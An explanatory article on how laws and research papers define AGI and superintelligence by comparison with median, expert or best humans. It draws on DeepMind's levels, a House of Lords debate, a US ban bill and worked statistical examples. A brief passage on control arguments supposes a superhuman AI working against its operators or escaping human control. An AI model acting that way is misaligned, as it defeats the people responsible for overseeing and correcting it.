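# Median-human baselines and the line between AGI and superintelligence in law

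## How definitions of AGI and superintelligence use a human comparator

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that surpasses humans across nearly all such tasks. In the strict sense, it must surpass the best humans or large groups of experts. Both ideas come from AI research and philosophy and have now reached legislatures. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI in January 2026. In September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in a press release titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

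The human comparator is the human performance against which a definition measures AI. It helps set a law's trigger point, the level of capability at which a prohibition begins to apply, so two laws that both ban "superintelligence" can ban different systems. For example, an AI system might write, program and plan slightly better than the median adult but worse than a good specialist in each field. A law against AI that matches the typical adult on most cognitive tasks has its trigger point at human-level AI and would ban this system. A law against AI that outperforms every human on nearly all tasks has a far higher trigger point and would allow the system until it had also overtaken the specialists.

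### The parts of a definition

A definition that compares AI with people has to specify which people to compare it with, which point in their range of scores is the threshold, how far the AI must exceed that threshold, and on how many tasks. Many definitions specify only some of these.

The reference population is the group of people whose performance a system is compared with. Most adults cannot translate from Finnish, so a poor translation program beats the typical adult but may still lose to every professional translator. Müller and Bostrom (2016) encountered this problem when they polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, as reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about machines able to do most human professions at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

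Next comes a point in that population's distribution of scores. The median is the score that half of the population reaches or exceeds. A percentile gives the share of the population that scores below a result, so someone at the 90th percentile has outscored 90% of the group. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence, uses different points for different labels: "weak" AGI performs tasks at average human level, and "partial" AGI performs most tasks at human expert level. (An average is not strictly a median, and where a few people score very high the two can lie well apart.)

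The margin is how far, if at all, the AI must outperform the comparator. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the US bill, sets the threshold at "match or exceed" human performance, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) reserves the term superintelligence for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". An AI exactly level with its comparator would meet only the first threshold.

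The last element is the breadth requirement, the share of tasks on which the AI must meet the comparator. An earlier US Senate bill on AI testing, as Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises it, has the same margin as the Sanders–Casar wording but applies it "across most domains" rather than across "a broad range of domains or tasks". An AI at human level on a third of all cognitive tasks might well cover a broad range of them, but it would not cover most.

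The labels "AGI" and "superintelligence" do little to clarify the human comparator. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) defines superintelligence as AI agents that can "generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities". OpenAI's charter defines AGI in much the same way, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Neither definition specifies a population or a point within it, such as the median. This matters little for Kolt's article, which is about how legal institutions would change once such agents are common, but a developer facing a criminal penalty would need a more precise definition.

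### Bostrom's definition

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has defined the comparator in more than one way. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. This definition takes all humans as its reference population, sets the comparison point at the very top, and requires a wide margin in nearly every field. Bostrom added that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and, although they can do things that no individual can, they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

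The better-known definition comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Müller and Bostrom quote. It covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 text refers to the best human brains, but this definition refers only to "humans" and doesn't specify which ones. A reader who takes that to mean typical humans will set a lower bar than the 1998 text allows. On any reading, the word "greatly" still keeps the bar above human level, unlike a definition that requires only matching humans.

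The poll that Müller and Bostrom conducted in the same period suggests that Bostrom had not lowered the standard. They used the typical human as the comparator for human-level AI, which they renamed "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid the associations of existing terms. For superintelligence, they asked about machines that greatly surpass "the performance of every human in most professions". The breadth requirement is "most professions" in both questions, but the comparator changes from the typical human to the best, and the margin from "at least as well" to "greatly surpasses".

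Those changes made a large difference to the answers. Of 549 people invited, 170 responded. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI greatly surpassing every human would follow typical-human AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. These forecasts predate large language models and are a poor guide to dates now. The questions also changed the point of comparison and the margin together, so the answers cannot show how much of the expected delay is due to each. But the respondents did not think that the two descriptions meant the same AI, and many expected years or decades to separate the two.

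Müller and Bostrom also wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify what "most" meant in the part of the definition they had held constant, and whether they had in mind most professions or the professions that most working people do. Counting professions gives a rare craft the same weight as retail work, while counting workers gives retail work more weight.

### The five levels of performance

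The most detailed attempt to quantify the human comparator is *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind. It reviews nine earlier definitions and finds the same gaps in several of them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and a co-author of the paper, had helped to popularise the description of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. According to the paper, this description leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?".

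"Levels of AGI" classifies systems in a grid. The rows grade performance on five levels, with a Level 0 below them for tools such as calculators that involve no AI. The columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Name of a general system at this level |
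|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" | Emerging AGI |
| 2: Competent | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" | Competent AGI |
| 3: Expert | "at least 90th percentile of skilled adults" | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | "at least 99th percentile of skilled adults" | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | "outperforms 100% of humans" | Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) |

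Level 2 is defined by the median. Morris and colleagues calculate percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1 instead uses an unskilled human as the comparator. The choice of population hardly matters at Level 5, because the system has to outperform everyone.

Level 5 also requires a smaller margin than Bostrom's definitions do. The AI can outperform all humans by any amount, whereas Bostrom requires it to outperform them greatly. An AI that was slightly better than the best chemist at chemistry, the best lawyer at law, and so on through nearly every field would be an ASI for Morris and colleagues but probably not for Bostrom.

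The breadth requirement keeps existing tools out of the top category. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, as "Superhuman Narrow AI" because it does that single task better than the world's top scientists. A ban that copied the Level 5 performance test without the breadth requirement would prohibit AlphaFold and chess programs such as Stockfish.

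The least developed part of the scheme is how broad a general system must be. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks", and it may do far better on some of them. The paper gives no figure for "most". It predicts that the eventual share will be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. It leaves open which tasks belong on the list and whether some of them, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose criticism *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports, object that the grid classes systems only as "narrow" or "general", and they propose five levels of generality instead. The objection is a serious one for anyone drafting a law. If one system reaches the skilled median on 60% of tasks and another on 95%, the percentile is exact in both cases, but a regulator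 could not tell from it whether the 60% system is an AGI.

Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions on their scale. They judged that many of them, including Legg's, best matched Competent AGI, while OpenAI's threshold better matched Exceptional AGI. This put Legg's definition, which refers to what people can "typically" do, at the 50th percentile and OpenAI's, which mentions only "humans", at the 99th. They give little reasoning for the OpenAI placement, and another reader could put it lower.

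### Median individuals and collectives of experts

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first posted in June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set the two terms much further apart. They define AGI as a system at roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, though their comparator is the median person among all of today's humans, not only skilled adults. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because current models already are, and they think only generality will be missing until then.

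For ASI, the report replaces the individual comparator with an organisation. An ASI has to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard for a collective is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. To give a sense of scale, the report describes tens of thousands of experts working for ten years on a single problem, whom the ASI must reliably outperform in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. An AI that beat each human individually but could still be beaten by a large research institute would therefore not qualify as ASI, although it would under the 2023 levels.

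The hypothetical experts may use only the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. This restriction keeps the comparator from rising as better tools improve human performance. Without it, humans could in the extreme case match an ASI on any task by building one and asking it. Morris and colleagues had already met a milder version of this problem when they suggested that the sensible comparison for judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough may be a driver with modern assistance technology, since that is who would otherwise be driving. A definition that doesn't specify which tools people may use leaves part of its comparator undefined, and that part grows as more people work with AI.

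Genewein and colleagues considered another test, "human obsolescence", under which an AI is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this aside because it might put the bar much higher still, and because people would be needed anyway to direct such a system towards results they find worthwhile.

None of this yields a sharp boundary, and the authors did not want one. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use the Legg–Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Their argument requires only that AGI and ASI lie far apart on this scale. That is enough for researchers mapping technical routes from one to the other, but a prohibition needs a specific threshold.

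The terms are hardest to apply to a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks but does not exceed them. Genewein and colleagues briefly remark that such a system would lie between their AGI and their ASI, and would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. Others would classify it as AGI. On the 2023 scale it would be an Expert or Exceptional AGI, depending on how skilled the experts are, and *Keep the Future Human* uses "full" AGI for a system that autonomously performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level. Technical usage therefore does not settle whether a ban on "superintelligence" would cover an AI that is as good as competent surgeons, engineers and lawyers at their respective work.

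### The levels in the House of Lords

Legislators have started to use these scales. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 26 January 2026 the Lords heard, in an answer to an oral question, that the definition of superintelligence was still being debated. Three days later, in a debate on a proposed moratorium reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026), peers used different human comparators. Lord Strasburger spoke of AI "far superior to the best human brains", Baroness Foster of systems capable of "outsmarting experts", and Lord Clement-Jones of AI "surpassing human intelligence across all domains". Lord Hunt, who opened the debate, quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on systems more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

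In *Superintelligent AI Debate*, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko told the House that the best definition of superintelligence was, paradoxically, in Google DeepMind's paper on AGI. He described the paper's five levels, from the unskilled human at level 1 to a system that outperforms all humans at level 5, and said that general AI was still at level 1. He used the terms slightly more loosely than the paper, calling AlphaFold already a "narrow ASI", whereas Morris and colleagues keep the name ASI for general systems. Lord Patel later used the same numbering, and the minister, Baroness Lloyd, credited Lord Tarassenko with bringing precision to the definitions.

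Lord Tarassenko did not want the moratorium, which he thought unenforceable, but he supported a commission on the ethical questions about superintelligence. More urgently, he asked the Government to begin consulting on how to regulate general AI when it moves from level 1 to level 2, a step he expected the next generation of frontier models to take. Level 2 is the 50th percentile of skilled adults, three levels below the one he had just given as the definition of superintelligence.

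## Why a median comparator puts the line at human-level AI

A statute could merge the two thresholds that Lord Tarassenko kept apart. If it banned superintelligence and defined it as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, it would ban human-level AI, because several researchers define AGI in nearly those words.

### The argument and its premises

The reasoning has two premises:

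1. The law bans any AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.
2. Every AGI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.

It follows that the law bans every AGI. The premise about the law is hypothetical for now, since texts such as the Sanders–Casar summary use the word "human" without specifying a population. The premise about AGI restates the definition by Genewein and colleagues, and "Levels of AGI" similarly describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

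Not everyone defines AGI this way, but the conclusion holds under most other definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes AGI as something like the ten most competent people you know combined into one, who also speaks 100 languages and works for less than the minimum wage. An AI that met either description would also match the median person on most tasks, so the ban would cover it. The ban would also cover weaker systems that meet neither definition.

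The premise fails only for someone who sets the bar for AGI below the median. The LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* does so with "baby AGI", a system that solves novel problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. A median rule would leave some of those systems legal. The post mainly attacks definitions that require an AGI to do anything that any human can do, a standard that perhaps no individual has ever met. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the interesting things humanity does are things most people cannot do, and that the old warnings about AGI concerned systems with those rarer abilities. Someone who agrees with the commenter will think a median ban applies too early, but must still accept that it covers AGI.

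Changing the law's wording weakens the argument more. If the law bans only AI that *far exceeds* the median person on most tasks, an AI that is level with the median on most tasks stays legal, even though it is an AGI by the definition above. If the law instead bans only AI that matches the median on *essentially all* tasks, an AI that does so on 70% of tasks also stays legal, even though it is an AGI if 70% counts as "most". Particular AGIs might still meet either of these stricter tests, but the definitions no longer imply that all of them do.

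If the law says only "human", nobody can check the argument until someone specifies the comparison. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions of AGI as matching or exceeding human performance fix neither the set of tasks nor the rule for combining the scores, and that claims to meet them depend on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that even with a representative human baseline, "human-level" would not measure generality, because human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. That seems right in theory but matters less for legislation, because a ban needs a threshold that a court can apply, not one that captures the essence of general intelligence. A median score on a specified set of tests would be such a threshold.

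### Ten tasks and one uneven AI

A small example shows how far apart the possible thresholds are. It uses ten tasks and scores an AI on each by its distance from the human average:

score = (AI's result − human mean) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's results spread around the mean. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use the same scale to describe jagged profiles, in which an AI is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. (On their figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two standard deviations above expert humans in competition mathematics and one below the human average on visual puzzles.)

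If human results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the median equals the mean and has a score of 0. The 90th percentile is at about 1.28 and the 99th at about 2.33. The best of 8 billion people is at about 6.3, because a normal curve puts only one person in 8 billion above that score.

Here is an invented AI:

| Task | AI's score | At or above the median? | Above the best human? |
|---|---|---|---|
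| Reading quickly | +7.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recalling facts | +6.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Solving mathematical problems | +4.0 | Yes | No |
| Writing computer programs | +3.0 | Yes | No |
| Summarising legal documents | +1.8 | Yes | No |
| Writing essays | +1.5 | Yes | No |
| Judging what people are feeling | +0.5 | Yes | No |
| Planning a long project | +0.2 | Yes | No |
| Interpreting diagrams | −0.5 | No | No |
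| Learning a new job over several weeks | −1.5 | No | No |

A rule against AI that matches the median human on most tasks bans this system, which does so on eight of the ten. The system is far below the threshold of a rule against AI that outperforms all humans on nearly all tasks, because it beats the best human on only two. To reach that threshold on all ten tasks, it would have to improve on the other eight, for example by 2.3 standard deviations in mathematics and 7.8 in learning a new job.

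The rules in between give mixed results. The AI reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks, so a 90th-percentile rule would cover it if "most" means more than half. It reaches the 99th percentile on only four, so it would stay legal under a 99th-percentile rule. It would also stay legal if "far exceeds the median" meant two standard deviations above it, a threshold it meets on only four tasks.

The figure of 6.3 is less reliable than the others, because test designers have plenty of data near the median but almost none at one in 8 billion, and real abilities may not follow a bell curve that far out. Morris, Altman and colleagues suggest capping scores at a level such as 3, so that a few extreme results do not outweigh the rest. This is sensible for comparing profiles, but it would make an all-humans rule impossible to apply using those scores. On a normal curve, about 11 million living people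 score above 3 on any given task, and a capped scale cannot distinguish the best person in the world from the others. A regulator could check an all-humans rule only by finding the top performers in each field and testing the AI against them.

Both rules so far count the tasks on which the AI reaches a threshold. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) turns this counting into a formula. It sorts the tasks into families, sets a quality threshold for each family, and calculates the share of families in which the AI's average result reaches the threshold. A law could instead average the scores. The invented AI's average is 2.25, far above the median person's, even though it is worse than most people at two of the tasks. If people's abilities on the ten tasks are moderately correlated (at 0.5), only about one person in 800 has an average that high.

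Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it lets a strength in one area make up for a total failure in another. Fourati instead uses a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise weak scores. Take an AI that scores 90 out of 100 in one domain and 10 in another. The ordinary average is 50. The geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, is 30. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, is 18. The harshest average in the family is the lowest score, 10. For the GPT-5 test scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the ordinary average is 58% and the harmonic mean is about zero. Fourati finds both ends of this range misleading and proposes averaging across it. A statute that gave a percentile but no rule for combining tasks would leave whoever ran the tests to choose between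 methods whose results can differ this much.

### Median scores and median people

Very few people could match the median on all ten tasks, so an AI that does is not like an ordinary person. Half of the population reaches the median on any one task. If the ten abilities are independent, the share that reaches it on all ten is (½)¹⁰, or 1 person in 1,024.

As Fourati notes, people who do well in one broad area of cognition tend to do well in others, so more people clear all ten medians than this calculation, which assumes independence, implies. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, the share would rise to 1 in 11.

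To prove this, we can draw eleven independent numbers for each person from the same normal distribution. Ten are skills, one for each task, and the eleventh is a handicap that affects every task equally. The person's score on a task is the skill for that task minus the handicap, divided by √2 to keep the standard deviation at 1. The handicap accounts for half of the variation in every score, so any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. A score is above the median of 0 exactly when the skill is larger than the handicap, so all ten scores are above 0 exactly when the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11. For *n* tasks, the same reasoning gives 1/(*n* + 1).

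Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, use a formula that holds for any positive correlation, and at 0.5 it gives the same answer. They also prove that, ignoring slower-changing factors, the share falls in inverse proportion to the number of tasks when the correlation is 0.5, and to the cube of that number when it is 0.25. With 100 tasks, 1 person in 101 would reach every median if the correlations were 0.5, and nobody alive would if the abilities were independent.

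The effect is much weaker if the rule requires only some of the tasks. In the proof above, the handicap is equally likely to take any place in the order of the eleven numbers, so a person is equally likely to clear zero medians, one, two, or any other number up to ten. That gives the right-hand column here:

| Reaches the median on at least | Share of people, independent abilities | Share of people, correlations of 0.5 |
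|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 tasks | 38% | 45% |
| 8 of 10 tasks | 5% | 27% |
| 9 of 10 tasks | 1% | 18% |
| 10 of 10 tasks | 0.1% | 9% |

A large minority of people can reach the median on most tasks, so it is fair to call that standard human level. Reaching the median on all of them takes unusual all-round ability. Someone whose total score is exactly average reaches the median, on average, on only five of the ten tasks. A law that banned AI "as capable as the median person" could mean either that person's uneven performance or the median on every task, which is much harder to match.

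The best-known demonstration of this effect uses body measurements. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) checked how many of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel were about average, meaning in roughly the middle 30%, on each of ten dimensions used in designing clothes. Of these men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Only 28 were average on the first five measurements, and none were average on all ten. If the measurements had been independent, only about six men would have been left after five, so correlation between them increased the number who qualified, but not enough for anyone to be average on all ten. Daniels's test was stricter than a median rule because it also excluded men who were larger than average, and bodies are only an analogy for cognitive skills. But in both cases, an imaginary person built from many averages may match few or no real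 people.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses an economic model to show how valuable such a combination can be. The model has fourteen workers: six coders with a skill of 9 in coding and 1 in writing, six writers with the reverse, and two coordinators with 1 in both. A worker's overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two skills, because a job needs both and the weaker one limits performance. Each coder or writer has a competence of 1.8, and the average across all fourteen workers is 1.69. An AI whose coding and writing skills each equal the group's mean for that skill, about 4.4, also has a competence of about 4.4, more than twice that of any individual worker.

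A coder and a writer working together would still outperform the AI, because their average skill is 5 in each task, which gives them a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and because of it they define superintelligence as AI that dominates every possible combination of human skills, not just every person. They chose the numbers for illustration, and the example depends on using means, because the median for a skill is very easy to reach when most of a population lacks that skill. Eight of the fourteen workers are weak at coding and eight are weak at writing, so the median skill is 1 in both, and an AI at the two medians would be no better than a coordinator.

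### When the weakest skill decides

The best argument against treating a median rule as a ban on human-level AI rests on the uneven, or "jagged", abilities of AI systems. If the rule covers all tasks, an AI meets it only when its weakest skill reaches the median, and by then its other skills may be far higher. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, concludes that "in practice the first human-level system is likely to be superhuman". Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks. In a talk published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner, a specialist in AI policy, argues that AI capabilities will probably stay extremely uneven. On this view, a law that said "median" and "all tasks" might apply only when superintelligence was already close.

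The invented AI can test this. Suppose that all ten of its scores rise together. The table shows how many standard deviations they must gain before each rule applies:

| Comparator | On 6 of 10 tasks | On 9 of 10 tasks | On all 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Already applies (since 1.5 ago) | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 99th percentile | +0.8 | +2.8 | +3.8 |
| Best human | +4.8 | +6.8 | +7.8 |

A median rule that requires all ten tasks applies after a gain of 1.5. At that point the AI outperforms the best human on two tasks and all but about one person in 740 on four more. Few people would call that human-level. A 99th-percentile rule that required only six tasks would have banned the AI earlier, after a gain of 0.8. So a law with a much higher comparator can trigger earlier than a median law because it requires fewer tasks.

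The objection is even stronger for a more jagged AI. A system that could hardly learn on the job at all might have a weakest score of −5.5 instead of −1.5. Its scores would have to rise by 5.5 before it reached the median on every task. By then it would outperform the best human on six of the ten tasks, and a further gain of only 1.3 would raise that to nine. In general, a rule of "median on all tasks" applies later than a rule of "better than every human on most tasks" if the sixth-best skill is more than 6.3 standard deviations above the weakest.

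The objection is correct about full breadth, but it doesn't apply to a rule that says "most". The invented AI met that rule when every score was 1.5 standard deviations lower. It was then below the median on four tasks and better than the best human on none. Changing "most" to "all" moves the trigger point by 3 standard deviations for the original profile and by 7 for the more jagged one. The second shift is larger than the distance from the median to the best human alive.

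The assumption that all skills improve together also favours the objection. Genewein and colleagues point out that progress itself may be uneven, and developers have a commercial reason to work on whatever their systems do badly. If the original AI's developer raised its two weak scores to 0 and changed nothing else, the median rule would apply on all ten tasks, but the system would still be below the 99th percentile on six of them. No definition can settle in advance how superhuman an AI will be when it clears every median, because that depends on how its weak skills catch up.

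One prominent forecast suggests a substantial gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, even if human-level AI must have full breadth. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" for one that covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. Legg's proposed test for AGI comes close to requiring full breadth. The AI must pass all the typical tasks, and teams of people must then search for months without finding a weak point. Legg still expects full AGI to come three to six years after minimal AGI, and places superintelligence beyond both. This is one researcher's estimate from an interview, but Legg takes AI's weakest skills seriously and still does not expect them to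 hold it back until all its other skills are superhuman.

Whether a law should wait until an AI's weakest skill reaches the median depends on what its drafters fear. Coey's *On Jaggedness* distinguishes work in which one success is enough, such as finding a proof or a new drug, from work in which one failure can be catastrophic, and argues that judging an AI by its worst performance is misleading when its abilities are very uneven. A legislature worried about an AI that could design weapons or take over computer networks has little reason to care whether it can also interpret diagrams. Requiring every skill to reach the median would also make the law easy to evade. A developer could keep a system legal indefinitely by leaving one skill that its customers did not need slightly below the median.

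The Sanders–Casar wording avoids this problem because it requires only a "broad range" of tasks. If "human" means the median human, this wording could cover a weaker AI than a rule that says "most" would. If five of the ten tasks counted as a broad range, the invented AI would have been illegal when its scores were 1.8 standard deviations lower than they are now, even though it was then worse than the median person at the other five tasks.

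## The case for drawing the line above the best humans

Many people who want to stop superintelligence would put the legal line much higher than this. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, concerns AI that outperforms everyone alive. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and people as far apart in US politics as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

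### Useful tools and the limits of control

On this view, a ban that started at human level would give up too many of AI's benefits. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026, the date of the current online copy), contrasts superintelligence with controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues there that such tools can deliver AI's benefits "far more reliably and safely", and that superintelligence is therefore unnecessary. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants developers to move quickly on tools that help cure diseases, but not to build autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control.

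The other argument for this line is about control. The actor Stephen Fry said bluntly that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. The reasoning is presumably that checking work takes a person or group roughly as competent as whoever did it, as when senior engineers review junior engineers' code or auditors check accounts. Plenty of people can still check an AI that is as good as an average employee, but nobody can check one that outperforms every human at nearly everything, and its operators could not expect to outwit it if it worked against them. The top of the human range is therefore a natural place for a legal line.

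In practice, skill and control do not always go together. People can often check work they could not have done themselves, such as a long mathematical proof that a computer verifies line by line. They can also lose control of things far less capable than they are, as some programmers did with computer worms they had written. The abilities of the best humans are therefore only a rough guide to the point at which people would lose control of an AI system.

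Bengio came close to separating the two levels. In the same press release, he said that AI could within a few years surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks", which is nearly a median standard. He expected such AI to help with major global problems and to carry significant risks. He said that scientists must work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people before AI advances towards superintelligence, but he did not say that everything below superintelligence should be legal.

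The other signatories didn't either. The tools they praise are mostly for specific problems, and an AI that can do most of what an office worker does is not obviously such a tool. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, even spoke of AGI instead of superintelligence, and said nobody should unleash it until its developers know it cannot escape human control. A person who wants to ban AGI can sign the Statement without contradiction. The Statement shows wide agreement on banning AI above the line, but much less on permitting AI below it.

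### Two definitions from one institute

The Statement's paragraph on the goals of leading AI companies describes superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The sentence below it that calls for a prohibition does not define the term. In the press release, Hardin defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks".

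Both versions compare the AI with every human, so neither is a median standard. But the press release drops the margin ("significantly") and lowers the breadth requirement from "essentially all" tasks to "most". The invented AI from the previous section beats the best human on two of its ten tasks and is below the median on two others. Suppose that "most" means six tasks, "essentially all" means nine, and "significantly" means by one standard deviation. If all the AI's scores rise together, they must gain 4.8 standard deviations to reach the press release's line and 7.8 to reach the Statement's. The difference of 3.0 is almost half the distance between the median person and the best of 8 billion. Two-thirds of the difference comes from the breadth requirement and the rest from the margin.

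When the invented AI reached the press release's line, but not yet the Statement's, it would outperform everyone at mathematics and programming, and only about one person in 2,000 would be better than it at learning a new job, its weakest task. The argument from control applies to this system almost as strongly as to one that meets the Statement's description, so the press release's wording fits that argument better.

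The press release's line also depends less on an AI's weak spots. If "essentially all" meant all ten tasks, the Statement's line would be 8.8 standard deviations away for the original AI, and 12.8 for the more jagged version whose weakest score is −5.5. The press release's line would be 4.8 away for both, because the four weakest skills don't affect it. But every task counts equally, so an AI could reach the line through reading, recall and other skills that pose little threat, or stay below it despite being better than anyone at planning and persuasion.

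News reports varied the wording further. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described the target as AI "vastly more capable than humans", and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) described it as AI "capable of outsmarting humans". AFP's phrase includes neither "all" nor any margin, so a reader could take it to cover AI that outsmarts ordinary people. That ambiguity does little harm in a news report about an open letter meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but a legislator who copied the phrase into a bill would be banning a different set of systems.

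### Aguirre's scale

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder and executive director, has worked out in more detail what to allow and what to stop. The scale in the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human* has separate grades for AI at average, expert and top-expert level. The essay gives Aguirre's own opinions, which are compatible with the institute's official position but do not state it.

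Aguirre thinks there is no single "human level". People differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of cognitive work, so the phrase has no fixed meaning even for one task. AI's abilities are also uneven. When Aguirre wrote, AI was already far better than people at rapid arithmetic but worse at abstract reasoning. Aguirre therefore picks out the levels of capability at which AI's effects on society change, and treats the names of those levels as convenient labels.

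| Aguirre's term | Performance | Aguirre's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive general-purpose AI ("weak" AGI) | Average human level, sometimes higher | o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive general-purpose AI ("partial" AGI) | Expert level on most tasks, with limited autonomy | Possibly o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
| "Full" AGI | Top expert level or above on essentially all tasks, with full autonomy | None |
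| Superintelligence | Far beyond the combined expertise of humanity | None |

The examples in the first row are models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Aguirre put them at average human level partly because of how people experienced them. According to Keep the Future Human, most users found such a system like a "smart but limited temp worker" who made them more productive, with mixed effects on the quality of their work. Society absorbed these systems fairly smoothly. Aguirre expects expert-competitive AI to be different because it would do valuable work independently, create new knowledge and only rarely make silly mistakes.

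Full AGI is a much higher standard. It combines high intelligence with generality and autonomy. The AI systems that Aguirre describes as current in *Keep the Future Human* lacked at least one of the three. Some were highly capable but narrow, and others were general but needed constant supervision. Aguirre argues that this combination is what makes people so effective, and that an AI with all three at top human level could replace people wholesale. In one of the essay's examples, a full AGI at a hospital could read every new medical paper, propose diagnoses, design treatments and run clinical trials as well as the hospital's best specialists, and could do so for several hospitals at once. A criminal gang could use the same abilities to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at the same time.

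No individual has abilities like these. Aguirre compares them to the combined abilities of a large group of top experts, which is why full AGI sits so near the top of the scale. This is also where Aguirre would stop. Chapters 8 and 9 of *Keep the Future Human* set out a way to prevent anyone from building AGI.

A ban on AGI in this sense would draw the line above the median human. By Aguirre's ratings, a law against AI at average human level would have outlawed products that millions of people were using in 2025, while a law against full AGI would have allowed them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also put AGI at expert level, using the term for AI that can do "the vast majority" of non-physical work as well as an expert could, including complicated projects that take months. But Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the median, so a statute that banned "AGI" without defining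 it could apply at either level.

On some readings, Aguirre's line for AGI is even higher than the institute's line for superintelligence. This table applies the rules to the invented AI, again assuming that "most" means six tasks, "essentially all" means nine and "significantly" means one standard deviation:

| Rule | Gain needed before it applies |
|---|---|
| Matches the median human on most tasks | None (already applies) |
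| Outperforms all humans on most tasks (press release) | +4.8 |
| Matches the best human on essentially all tasks (full AGI, if "top expert" means the best person alive) | +6.8 |
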